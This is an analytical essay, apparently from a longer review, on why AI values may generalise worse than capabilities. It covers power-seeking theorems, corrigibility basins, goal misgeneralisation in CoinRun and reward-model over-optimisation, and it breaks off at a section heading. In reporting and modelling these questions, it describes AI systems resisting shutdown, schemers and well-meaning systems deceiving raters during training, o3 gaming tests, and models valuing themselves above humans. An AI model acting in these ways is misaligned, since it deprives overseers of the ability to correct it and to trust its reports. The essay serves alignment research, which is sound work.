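Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. When one set of options contains a copy of another, with the states relabelled, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set or treat the two equally. The exact conditions depend on how the sets connect to the rest of the environment. In Pac-Man, for example, an immediate death leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated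 to the game's score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the fraction for avoiding shutdown from one half to three quarters in a small example, and adds that perhaps only one in a million reward functions of this type would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues note that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. It is also not true by definition that optimal policies seek power. In one of the team's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the action that leads to less power is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions, because going to the state with more power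 would be a detour.

The theorems also provide little information about which goals training produces. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than picking one at random, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly address this by considering the set of all goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training and assuming that the agent learns one of them. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. How well this result describes a real model depends on the network's inductive bias, which determines which of those goals it tends to learn.

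Thorstad makes a more basic objection, that we learn little about the agents training could easily have produced by rearranging a reward function. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, which he values at −100, −150 and −500. A crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 ways of assigning these values to the four actions. But this doesn't make him lucky to be law-abiding, because his upbringing was never likely to rearrange his values in that way.

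His "Dreamland" example draws a seemingly absurd conclusion from the theorems. Suppose that developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, so developers could make agents safe by building a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all those states as more or less the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The objection seems right about predictions based only on counting states, but it doesn't show that agents have no use for power.

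*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that instrumental convergence contains a "kernel of truth", because power helps with a wide range of goals. But it argues that this is more likely to predict what agents do if they have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

### Whether training has basins of its own

Another commenter in Barnett's thread rejected the whole picture. The commenter argued that machine learning has no attractors apart from the mechanisms that produce them, and that developers control every gradient their training uses. On this view, a system acquires its wants from the behaviour that training reinforces, not from an abstract space of possible agents, and developers can make that training as sensitive to human morality as they like. If they never reward a certain kind of coherence, the system won't develop it. The commenter put not throwing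 coffee at someone who asks for a cup in the same basin as not killing everyone when asked for a cancer cure.

The objection is correct that only developers' updates change a network's weights. It does the least damage to the argument about shared skills, which concerns what those updates have in common. Careful reasoning helps with both proofs and programs, regardless of which tasks developers choose. A developer would struggle to assemble a large set of useful tasks that didn't reward general competence. So although the basin comes from gradients that developers choose, many other choices would produce much the same basin.

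The objection only partly applies to self-repair, because a model can do some of it while working, without any update to its weights. By correcting its errors, a system can be more reliable on a long task than training made it on any single step. But lasting improvements depend on what developers reinforce, or on notes and other memory that they let the system keep.

The objection is strongest against the idea that a model becomes more competent because it wants to. If developers choose all the data and score every answer, a model's wish to be better at chemistry has no effect on its weights unless the wish changes its answers. If the model could instead choose its own practice problems, gather resources for its own training or help to design its successor, its wish for competence would influence which updates happen, and this would be true for almost any goal it had.

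None of this establishes that e must be small. Developers choose the gradients, so they could reward honesty on every coding task. The shared-skills mechanism implies that they would have to do this deliberately, whereas general competence improves as a by-product of almost any useful training. Honesty therefore takes more precision to train than competence, but this doesn't settle how good the result would be if developers made the effort.

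### Where attraction and complexity predict different things

Attraction and description length lead to different predictions in cases like these:

| Case | If description length decides | If attraction decides |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that is short for the model to express, but that few tasks reward | The model tends to acquire it | The model doesn't acquire it |
| A skill with a very long description that many tasks reward | The model needs a great deal of data | The model acquires it from many different kinds of training |
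| Two equally skilled models with different goals, given the same further training on skills alone | Both drift towards the shortest goal that fits | Each keeps its own goal |

Pretraining is an example of the second case, but it fits both explanations. Models become competent even though competence takes up billions of weights, which would be puzzling if only description length mattered. But they also train on trillions of tokens, so even a learner with a strong preference for short descriptions could have acquired something long. A better test would hold the amount of data fixed and vary the kind of task. If the attraction explanation is right, very different sets of tasks would produce much the same general skills.

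The toy model and a simplicity prior differ more clearly in the third case, where e = 0. The toy model predicts that a goal stays where it started, while a simplicity prior favours the same short goal whatever the starting point. The experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues fits the toy model better, since identical fine-tuning left models with different values if they had earlier been trained on text about different specifications. But the fine-tuning was short, and the models might have converged with more of it.

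*Selective Generalization* reported that training for new capabilities erodes alignment, which doesn't fit the idea that a model's goal stays fixed during training. The model could be drifting towards a goal with a shorter description, its growing competence could be damaging its alignment, as Soares predicts, or new training could be overwriting whatever it learned most recently, as in ordinary forgetting. Researchers could test these explanations by giving two equally skilled models different goals, one with a short description and one with a long one, and then training both on the same coding tasks, graded only by tests. If models drift towards shorter goals, the model with the longer goal should move towards the shorter one while the other keeps its goal. If the cause is forgetting, both should move back towards how they behaved before they learned either goal. If Soares is right, both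 should come to resist shutdown as their skill grows.

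## Whether good values could correct themselves too

A model trying to design a sound bridge has a reason to fix its faulty logarithms, but according to *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, it has no comparable reason to fix a faulty value. Suppose training meant to teach niceness also gave the model a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it, because raters rewarded some flattery. The model may notice this desire and dislike it, but it may instead decide it dislikes being nice, or merge the two into a new trait. It can judge its desires only by its other desires, and it has no outside evidence, such as a failed program or collapsed bridge, of which one is mistaken.

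The post allows one exception, for a model that wants to have whatever values its trainers want it to have. Such a model would count its own flaws as mistakes. But trainers would first have to instil this desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's decisions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that a rough version of the desire would be enough.

### Christiano's broad basin

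In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano uses the word broadly, to mean that a system helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and keep control of their resources. His main candidate for such a system is one that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. When the overseer presses the off button, it switches off simply because the overseer wants it to.

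Most agents would rather build successors that share their own preferences, so a distortion in an agent's values tends to persist in the next generation. A corrigible agent would rather its successors share the overseer's preferences. Even if it misunderstands those preferences slightly, it knows that the overseer would want a more accurate version, so many imperfect starting points converge on the same result. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam.

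If a system defers to its overseer only because deferring serves the long-term values they share, a slight difference in those values makes them adversaries, and the system stops deferring. Christiano therefore claims a broad basin of attraction for corrigibility, but not for every goal that resembles what people want. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) raises the possibility that human values have one too. People with roughly decent values sometimes argue themselves into better ones, but they do it by appealing to values they already hold, such as fairness.

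Christiano concedes that some small changes to a mind would still take it out of the ravine. A learned model of the overseer could also fail on unfamiliar inputs, and he hopes to reduce this risk with adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause failures. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), a critique by Jeremy Gillen, quotes a similar argument from Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility a system's only goal. Harms argues that an almost-corrigible system won't resist modification, so its creators can gradually make it fully corrigible.

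### Self-correction in the toy model

In the toy model of training, only value supervision, with strength e, moves a system's goal towards the intended one. Let x be the distance between the two goals. To represent Christiano's claim, suppose that a system within a distance w of the intended goal also corrects itself, with strength s:

dx/dt = −2(e + s)x, if x < w

dx/dt = −2ex, if x ≥ w

Now suppose that supervision ends, so e = 0. If the system is at a distance x₀ inside w, the distance shrinks towards zero with nobody supervising:

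x(t) = x₀ · exp(−2st)

If x₀ is outside w, then x(t) = x₀, and the goal stays where it was.

This example uses w = 0.3 and s = 0.5, with e = 0.01 and a starting distance of 1 as before. If the developer stops training at t = 2.3, when the loss has almost vanished, the goal stays outside the basin for good. Training until t = 61 brings the goal just inside, and the system then closes 99% of the remaining gap in another 4.6 units of time, compared with 230 for supervision alone. A basin could therefore save developers most of the training time, but only if they first brought the goal close enough to enter it.

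The term s covers changes to a system that it makes itself or helps people make. If neither the system nor anyone else can change its weights, s is zero regardless of the system's goals.

### Whether corrigibility survives competence

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to avoid shutdown and modification. Soares compares trained habits such as accepting shutdown to the arithmetic mistakes that people stop making once they understand arithmetic. In the toy model, this is a push of strength p away from the intended goal. For a fully competent system inside the basin, with supervision over,

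dx/dt = −2sx + p

The two forces balance at x = p/(2s). If s = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the system settles 0.1 away from the intended goal, which may be tolerable. If p = 0.4, the balance point is at 0.4, outside the basin, and even a system that starts with exactly the intended goal leaves the basin after about 1.4 units of time. A system that starts in the basin stays there only if p is less than 2sw.

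Christiano thinks p should be close to zero for the kind of system he has in mind. An overseer has preferences about whether the system's goals change, and he argues that a system acting on those preferences has no motive to protect a goal the overseer wants to change. This would make it an exception to the usual argument that almost all agents will protect their goals from change. He also thinks that predicting that people don't want to be misled takes little skill compared with devising a deception, and that smarter systems will predict this better. Yudkowsky considers this a very human-centred idea of what is easy.

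The reply works for a system that has the overseer's current preferences as its goal. Soares doubts that training produces such a goal and expects it to produce a set of habits instead. So the two disagree about whether training gets a system into the basin and how strong the push is once it is there.

Yudkowsky also worries, in a passage Christiano quotes, that a system might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then reconsider corrigibility when it is more intelligent and behave in extreme ways. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a separate principle it could reconsider. He offers only his own expectations as evidence for this claim about how future systems will work internally.

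Gillen accepts that developers can fix the faults they see. He compares them to shipbuilders who can only test on a lake. They will soon fix every leak, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and for that they need a theory of how oceans differ from lakes. AI developers have no such theory. They can also train away examples of bad behaviour without knowing whether they have removed its cause. For example, a system might seek the approval of an overseer that it imagines. If the imagined overseer doesn't become more detailed as the system gets smarter, the system will easily win arguments against the overseer. Tests on an earlier version wouldn't reveal this, and the system itself might not know.

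One commenter asked why a system couldn't notice such a change as it happened and report it. Gillen agreed that this was possible, and that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, but he expects many changes to be too fast or too messy to catch. Another asked why he was so confident that the system would have no sound corrigible motive underneath. He replied that training leaves the motive underspecified, and said one could see this as generalising Carlsmith's counting argument. His conclusion that this approach is nearly certain to fail therefore has the same weakness as other counting arguments. His point about testing is stronger, because it implies that developers may be unable to tell whether a system is inside w.

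### Millidge's case that judging is easier than doing

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge reverses the usual claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He had read an offhand remark in a machine learning paper that reward models usually generalise better than the models they train. He reasons that if judging outcomes is easier than achieving them, a system's values should hold up in more situations than its skills.

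Developers often build a reward model by adding a small network, or even a single layer, to a large pretrained model, and this works well without much effort. Millidge takes this as evidence that judging is easy. He adds that people love to discuss values, so a model learns them from its training text with almost no extra work. Both points support the view that values have a short conditional description. But a reward model learns what raters approve of, and Millidge himself warns that it may have weaknesses that a more powerful model could find if trained directly against it without restraint.

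Millidge also appeals to theory, where checking a proof is much easier than finding one. He thinks people can likewise tell easily whether a hypothetical situation would be good, but find it far harder to bring one about. However, a hypothetical situation comes with its consequences already described, while judging a new drug requires finding out what it does, which takes skill. A proof also contains everything its checker needs, whereas a rater who reads a model's summary of a program it wrote can't see whether the program runs.

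A system can also be cautious about values by treating anything uncertain as bad. Suppose it rates a familiar plan at 5, give or take 1, and a strange plan at 8, give or take 4. If it subtracts twice the margin of error, the scores become 3 and 0, and it chooses the familiar plan. Millidge thinks uncertainty is a bigger problem for skill, because a system has to explore and handle risk in just the right way to reach a particular outcome. This seems to be an advantage for values, but caution only protects against errors that the system's margins of error account for. For example, if raters have always preferred confident summaries, the system will rate confident summaries highly, with a small margin of error.

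The rest of his evidence is about people. He says that very few human problems come from judging bad situations to be good, and that young children know what they want long before they can get it. The first claim is doubtful, since whole societies have judged slavery acceptable. The second is true, but it shows that a learner can have definite goals early, not that it has the goals its parents hoped for.

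Byrnes restates the optimists' argument in a way that avoids most of these problems. People have preferences about things that nobody knows how to do. He has no idea how to make a super-plague, for instance, but he is against making one. So if training can give a system people's preferences, those preferences will already cover actions beyond its current abilities. This is a good answer to the objection that developers would have to teach values again for each new skill. But the argument still depends on training giving the system those preferences, and Millidge says he doesn't completely understand how to do this for systems that act partly without planning.

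### The evolution analogy

Pessimists often point to humans as the one known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes, including through relatives. Our ancestors couldn't have reasoned about fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and in their environment both behaviours increased fitness. Modern people can reason about fitness, but as Soares points out, they didn't start to eat and have sex for the sake of it, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

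The Goodfire post uses the same history to compare a skill with a goal. A rush of adrenaline helps someone who meets a tiger but not someone taking a maths test, so people try to stay calm in tests. Sexual desire also leads to fewer children than it once did, yet people aren't particularly motivated to correct that, because they work around inherited responses that interfere with what they want and have no similar reason to change the wants themselves.

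Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this history is no guide to AI training. Evolution only adjusts genomes, each of which builds a brain that learns for a lifetime and then dies. At two updates a second for 20 years, a brain goes through about 1.2 billion learning steps for each step of evolution. Once people could pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope thinks this explains the sudden rise in human abilities. AI developers could not get a similar jump this way, because they already spend most of their computation on one large training run instead of millions of small ones that they throw away.

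His separate objection about goals is that modern people are the product of a different training run from ancestral people, because their brains learned from rewards and sensory feedback in the modern world. They are not ancestral people moved to a new environment, so their love of ice cream is poor evidence about what a trained AI system would want in a new situation.

Pope seems right that we can't use evolution to predict how suddenly AI will improve or how badly its values will generalise. Evolution still shows that an optimisation process can produce a capable agent that doesn't want what the process selected for. But we now have more direct evidence of a similar gap in AI systems, such as METR's finding that o3 gamed tests in ways it acknowledged the user didn't want.

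Pope also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability, and predicts that none of the advances would seriously disrupt any of the techniques. Most of the advances are changes to architecture or training methods. He recommends testing the prediction, which would take 88 experiments to cover every pair. He is more worried about AI systems that refine their own training data, because models get their values mostly from data and small effects could build up over several generations. *Selective Generalization* reported a loss of alignment that gives some support to his concern about data, though the models in that work did not choose their own training data.

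### Learning alone and learning under supervision

Byrnes (2025) agrees that evolution is a poor analogy and offers a story instead. A demigod called Ev designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. She wants people to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar, tests the design in Africa and leaves. When she comes back, people are eating ice cream, exploring video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev stands for the programmers, and a human lifetime of learning stands for training. Byrnes argues that Ev would be surprised, though not necessarily disappointed, since people still have children and we don't know exactly what she wanted.

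People can generate new ideas, select the ones that make sense and keep building on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. A system that learns this way keeps finding options its designers never considered. Reality corrects its beliefs along the way, but not its values.

Byrnes concludes that the two camps are partly assuming different systems. If people take part in every step of the learning, they can say what they want whenever new options appear, and the system's alignment may keep up. If a system learns on its own for a long time, its motives have to persist through a series of changes that nobody has checked. In the toy model, competence rises in both cases, but e stays above zero in the first and falls to zero in the second. Byrnes thought the models available when he wrote couldn't yet learn on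 their own in this open-ended way, so their good behaviour couldn't settle the question.

A commenter replied that developers give models a far more detailed specification than Ev's few drives, including court judgments, philosophy books and millions of stories about how people felt. That detail should leave a system closer to the intended goal when supervision ends. But a system that learns alone for long enough may need both a good starting point and a tendency to correct itself, and the first does not guarantee the second.

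Byrnes leans pessimistic, partly because he thinks obedience isn't enough for a good future. He argues that governments knowingly fund research on dangerous viruses, and that an AI system that followed their preferences wouldn't stop it. A system that corrected such mistakes would have to question human preferences, so the optimists' argument that it could rely on those preferences would no longer apply. The same problem limits Christiano's basin of attraction, because systems in it move towards what their overseers want, even when that is unwise.

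### Whether larger models come to share values

If good values had a wide basin, larger models from different developers might come to share them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the preferences of 23 language models using 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, presented each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility to each outcome with mean μ and variance σ²:

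P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. If x's mean is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, a model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Utilities described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller models. Larger models also had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%.

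These results are evidence that larger models are more coherent, not that they agree with each other. Two models could be perfectly coherent and still rank all 500 outcomes in opposite orders. Mazeika and colleagues treat convergence between models as a separate topic. Even if models converge, that might be because developers train them on much the same text.

Larger models could also converge on bad values. Mazeika and colleagues found cases in which models valued themselves above humans or opposed the interests of particular people, despite the developers' safety measures. They also trained a model to match the values of a citizen assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios. This suggests that training can still change a model's values and that any natural pull on them isn't overwhelming. Their main results also rely on the preferences models state, and o3's behaviour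 shows that models don't always act on what they say.

Later experiments on training give little sign that models are converging on the same values. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that models took different values from identical fine-tuning, and Domingues and colleagues found that bad examples misaligned some models more than others. But both studies are about how models respond to training, not which outcomes they prefer, so they are only indirect evidence about convergence.

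### A test for a basin

A direct test would require slightly misaligned models and no outside reward. For example, researchers could train some copies of a model to oversell their work in 2% of reports, others in 10% and others in 50%. Over several rounds, each copy would review its own reports, rewrite anything it thought it should have done differently, and train on the results, without a score from any person or other model. If honesty has a basin, overselling should decline in the copies that started with small faults but persist in those with large ones. The starting rate that divides the two groups would be an estimate of w.

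Researchers would need to rule out two other explanations. The copies might return to how they behaved before they learned to oversell, so the experiment should include a model that was never honest. Or any goal might correct itself this way. For example, a model that usually flatters people but is occasionally blunt might train itself to stop being blunt. If flattery repaired itself as readily as honesty, the experiment would show that models become more consistent, but not that they tend towards good values.

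Christiano, Gillen, Byrnes and the Goodfire post all rely on reasoning and analogy, and none reports an experiment like this. Turner and Soligo's team saw narrowly misaligned models become broadly misaligned during further training, but the training data were driving the change throughout. Constitutional AI, one of the alignment techniques on Pope's list, is closer in that a language model rewrites texts and then trains on them. However, developers supply the principles that guide the rewriting, so any improvement might come from those principles rather than the model's own values. Researchers could adapt the method by removing the principles and starting with models whose faults differ in size.

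## Why skills get better feedback than values

In ordinary training, something outside the model scores its answers, so the model doesn't have to correct its own faults. According to the feedback explanation, these scores are more accurate for skills than for values. A program runs or fails, and a next-word prediction is right or wrong. But people or other models judge a system's values from what it shows them, and the system can mislead or flatter them.

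### Random errors and shared errors

Feedback on skills also contains errors, but whether raters share the same errors matters more than how many they make. Suppose each rater independently prefers the worse of two answers 10% of the time. A majority vote of three raters is then wrong 2.8% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 0.03% of the time. But if all raters prefer a confident summary to an accurate one in the same 10% of cases, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, however many raters vote. Shared errors seem more likely in feedback on values, because most people respond to flattery.

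In the toy model of training, supervision of strength e pulls the system's goal g towards the intended goal g*. On the attraction explanation, the trouble is that e is small. On the feedback explanation, the pull may be strong but aimed at the wrong place. If the raters' shared error shifts the target by b, the loss is

L = (1 − c)² + e(g − g* − b)²

and the goal settles at g* + b however large e is. Doubling the amount of supervision only gets it there in half the time. The remedy is better judges rather than more judgements.

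Feedback also differs from complexity, because a goal with a short description can be hard to check and one with a long description can be easy to check:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Win at chess | Never sound surer than you are |
| Long description | Recite a telephone directory | Act on everything that people value |

The feedback explanation accounts for why models know so much about values they don't always act on. Pretraining compares every prediction with the actual text, including predictions about what people admire or condemn, so a model gets about as good feedback on its knowledge of ethics as on its knowledge of chemistry. Developers mostly rely on ratings only later, when they try to make the model act on what it knows about ethics.

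### Whether good values cost points

The August 2026 Goodfire post goes further, arguing that a system which truly wanted what its developers want would not achieve the lowest loss, even on tasks just like those in its training. For example, raters might reward agreeableness more than sincerity. A well-meaning system would sometimes not tell them what they want to hear, so training would favour a system with a different goal that did, even with no deception and no unfamiliar situations.

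Another example in the post is a system with something like human empathy. During training on mathematics, it might spend some of its reasoning on whether this is the best use of its time, or on whether its overseers think well of it. A system with a stranger goal that let it stay absorbed through ten million calculus problems would score slightly higher. According to the post, the problem will probably grow as developers rely more on long, open-ended tasks, because it is harder to guess which goals would earn the highest scores on them.

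Even a small advantage can matter if training pushes hard enough. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the best possible policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(k · r(y))

where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the score and k is the strength of the push. Suppose a candid reply scores 8.0, a flattering one scores 8.1, and the original model was equally likely to give either. With k = 10, the flattering reply becomes 2.7 times as likely as the candid one. With k = 50, it becomes 148 times as likely.

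The flattery example is much stronger than the mathematics one because the rewarded answer there differs from the right one. Having good values doesn't require thinking about them while doing mathematics, just as a kind accountant can add up a column of figures without thinking about people in need. The argument also concerns the lowest possible loss, which training may never reach. If general sincerity is easier for a network to learn than selective flattery, training might stop at sincerity without gaining the last tenth of a point.

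A well-meaning system that understood its situation could avoid losing points. Byrnes argued that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever it ultimately wanted, and the same is true of a capable system with good values. The well-meaning system might flatter the raters so that training wouldn't change its values. But it would then be deceiving its developers in every rated conversation, and training would reinforce the deception.

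The post does not measure how many points a model loses by having good values. Developers could estimate this by comparing a model's scores with and without an instruction to be scrupulously candid. If the gap were close to zero for their raters and tasks, the argument would lose most of its force there.

### The coin at the end of the level

Even an accurate reward may not determine which goal a system learns. Langosco, Koch and colleagues give the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), with the coin experiment that came up in the dispute over counting goals. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at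 the right-hand end.

When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but the training levels never separated the intended goal of getting the coin from the proxy goal of moving right. The levels did test the agent's skill, because an agent that couldn't avoid the obstacles would fail whichever goal it had.

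Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, since the coin is often on its path. The researchers think the agent's small advantage could come entirely from its skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

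Langosco and colleagues also checked which proxy their agent had learned. It turned out that a single training run had produced two different ones. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, so it wasn't aiming for the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and adding a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates.

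The network's inductive bias affects which proxy it learns. In another of the team's experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line (89% of 102 trials). *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency in different mazes, where shape usually counted for more than colour. Brown and Young trained agents through more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them on pairs of objects that they had not faced together. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For 89.73% of the held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. So the agents had acquired definite preferences that the reward did not determine.

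Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. A language model, by contrast, has the concept of an honest report before fine-tuning. So although CoinRun shows how accurate feedback can fail to determine which goal an agent learns, it is weak evidence about which goal a better-informed learner would adopt.

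### How many telling cases training needs

The obvious remedy is to include cases in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues did this in just 2% of their training levels, with good results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to learn to seek coins anywhere.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so an agent can learn the proxy goal of going to the corner instead of finding the cheese. In two of the games, ordinary training produced the proxy goal until the two goals required different behavior in about 10% of the levels. In the third, about 1%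 was enough to prevent this.

They also prove that rare cases may not be enough. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of levels distinguish the two goals. An agent with the proxy goal does as well as possible on all the other levels, so it loses at most α in average reward. If training stops within ε of the best possible average, and ε is at least α, the reward does not rule this agent out. If α is 1%, for instance, a mouse that always heads for the corner averages at most 0.01 below the best possible reward.

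Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents mainly on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets:

regret = max V − V(agent)

A mouse that goes to the corner instead of the cheese misses the most reward when the cheese is far from the corner. This shortfall is called regret, and the training method shows the mouse more of the levels where it is high. In the cheese game, the method worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner. The most advanced version avoided teaching the mouse to seek the corner at every nonzero share the team tried, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on an algorithm that calculated the best possible reward exactly. When the same method had to estimate that reward from the agent's own past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game.

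The method also assumes a reliable reward on the levels that separate the goals, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. For a model that reports on its own code, the separating cases are programs whose faults reviewers tend to miss. Developers lack a reliable score for those programs, so they can't use regret to direct training towards them.

Another approach is to ask a person at the right moment. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm to produce two candidate goals, moving right and getting the coin, from new levels without any reward. A person could then choose between the goals by comparing two pictures. With that one bit of information, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary to the researchers' own company, so the result is hard for others to check. Still, the result fits the earlier argument that picking out a goal takes few bits once the system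 has the right candidates. Trinh and Nguyen let agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved their performance. However, an agent that doesn't represent the coin has no reason to be uncertain about it, and when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes.

### Pushing too hard on a learned score

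Accurate rewards like CoinRun's are rare for conversation, so developers often train a reward model on human choices, then train the language model to score highly on it. This can raise the score while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Measuring the effect precisely with human ratings is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the six-billion-parameter one.

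Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, a measure of how far optimisation has moved it. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest, the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β how quickly it comes to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The table below applies the formula for choosing among n answers, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

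| Number of answers | Distance d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 148 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these values, picking the answer with the highest learned score out of 24 million is no better than taking the first one, even though that score would be very high.

Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the learned score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance, half of any rise in the score reflects real improvement. Such noise would slow progress but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues think the reversal mostly comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favouring longer answers after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise differs from this kind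 of error in the same way that random errors among raters differ from shared ones.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Later work suggests that over-optimisation affects more than one method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and notes that it can appear before training completes one pass through the data.

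### How far ratings can take a model

The newest measurements concern how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality among answers, p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request, and K is the limit on the KL divergence from the original model.

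The M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the system has no information about the quality of any others. At best, it can pick the top answer among those it has information about. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, which grows very slowly with n. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%, and doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion.

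Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the highest quality reached. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on ln M did about as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. When they added random noise that changed about a third of the judge's choices, the √(ln M) curve still accounted for about 95 to 96% of the variation. They didn't test shared errors, such as a consistent preference for confident answers. They also used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy.

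The formula also suggests why automatic tests are so valuable. A developer with an accurate test can score every new answer, which removes the limit from M and leaves only the limit from K. For qualities that need human judgement, each further improvement requires many times more comparisons than the last. Shared errors are an additional problem that the theory leaves out, since it assumes that the judge's preferences reflect true quality apart from random noise.

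Ratings may also become less accurate as the system under review becomes more capable, though Gao and colleagues found a little evidence against this. When they optimised models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, true quality peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between learned and true scores was almost the same. But they compared only two sizes, both too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and they warn that their results may not extend to systems that can.

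Their set-up treated the large reward model's preferences as correct by definition, so it also left out a basic problem with human judges, who sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If raters find it harder to see through appearances as tasks become more difficult, ratings could get worse as systems become more capable, even if the reward model copies those ratings perfectly.

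### From gaming tests to wider misconduct

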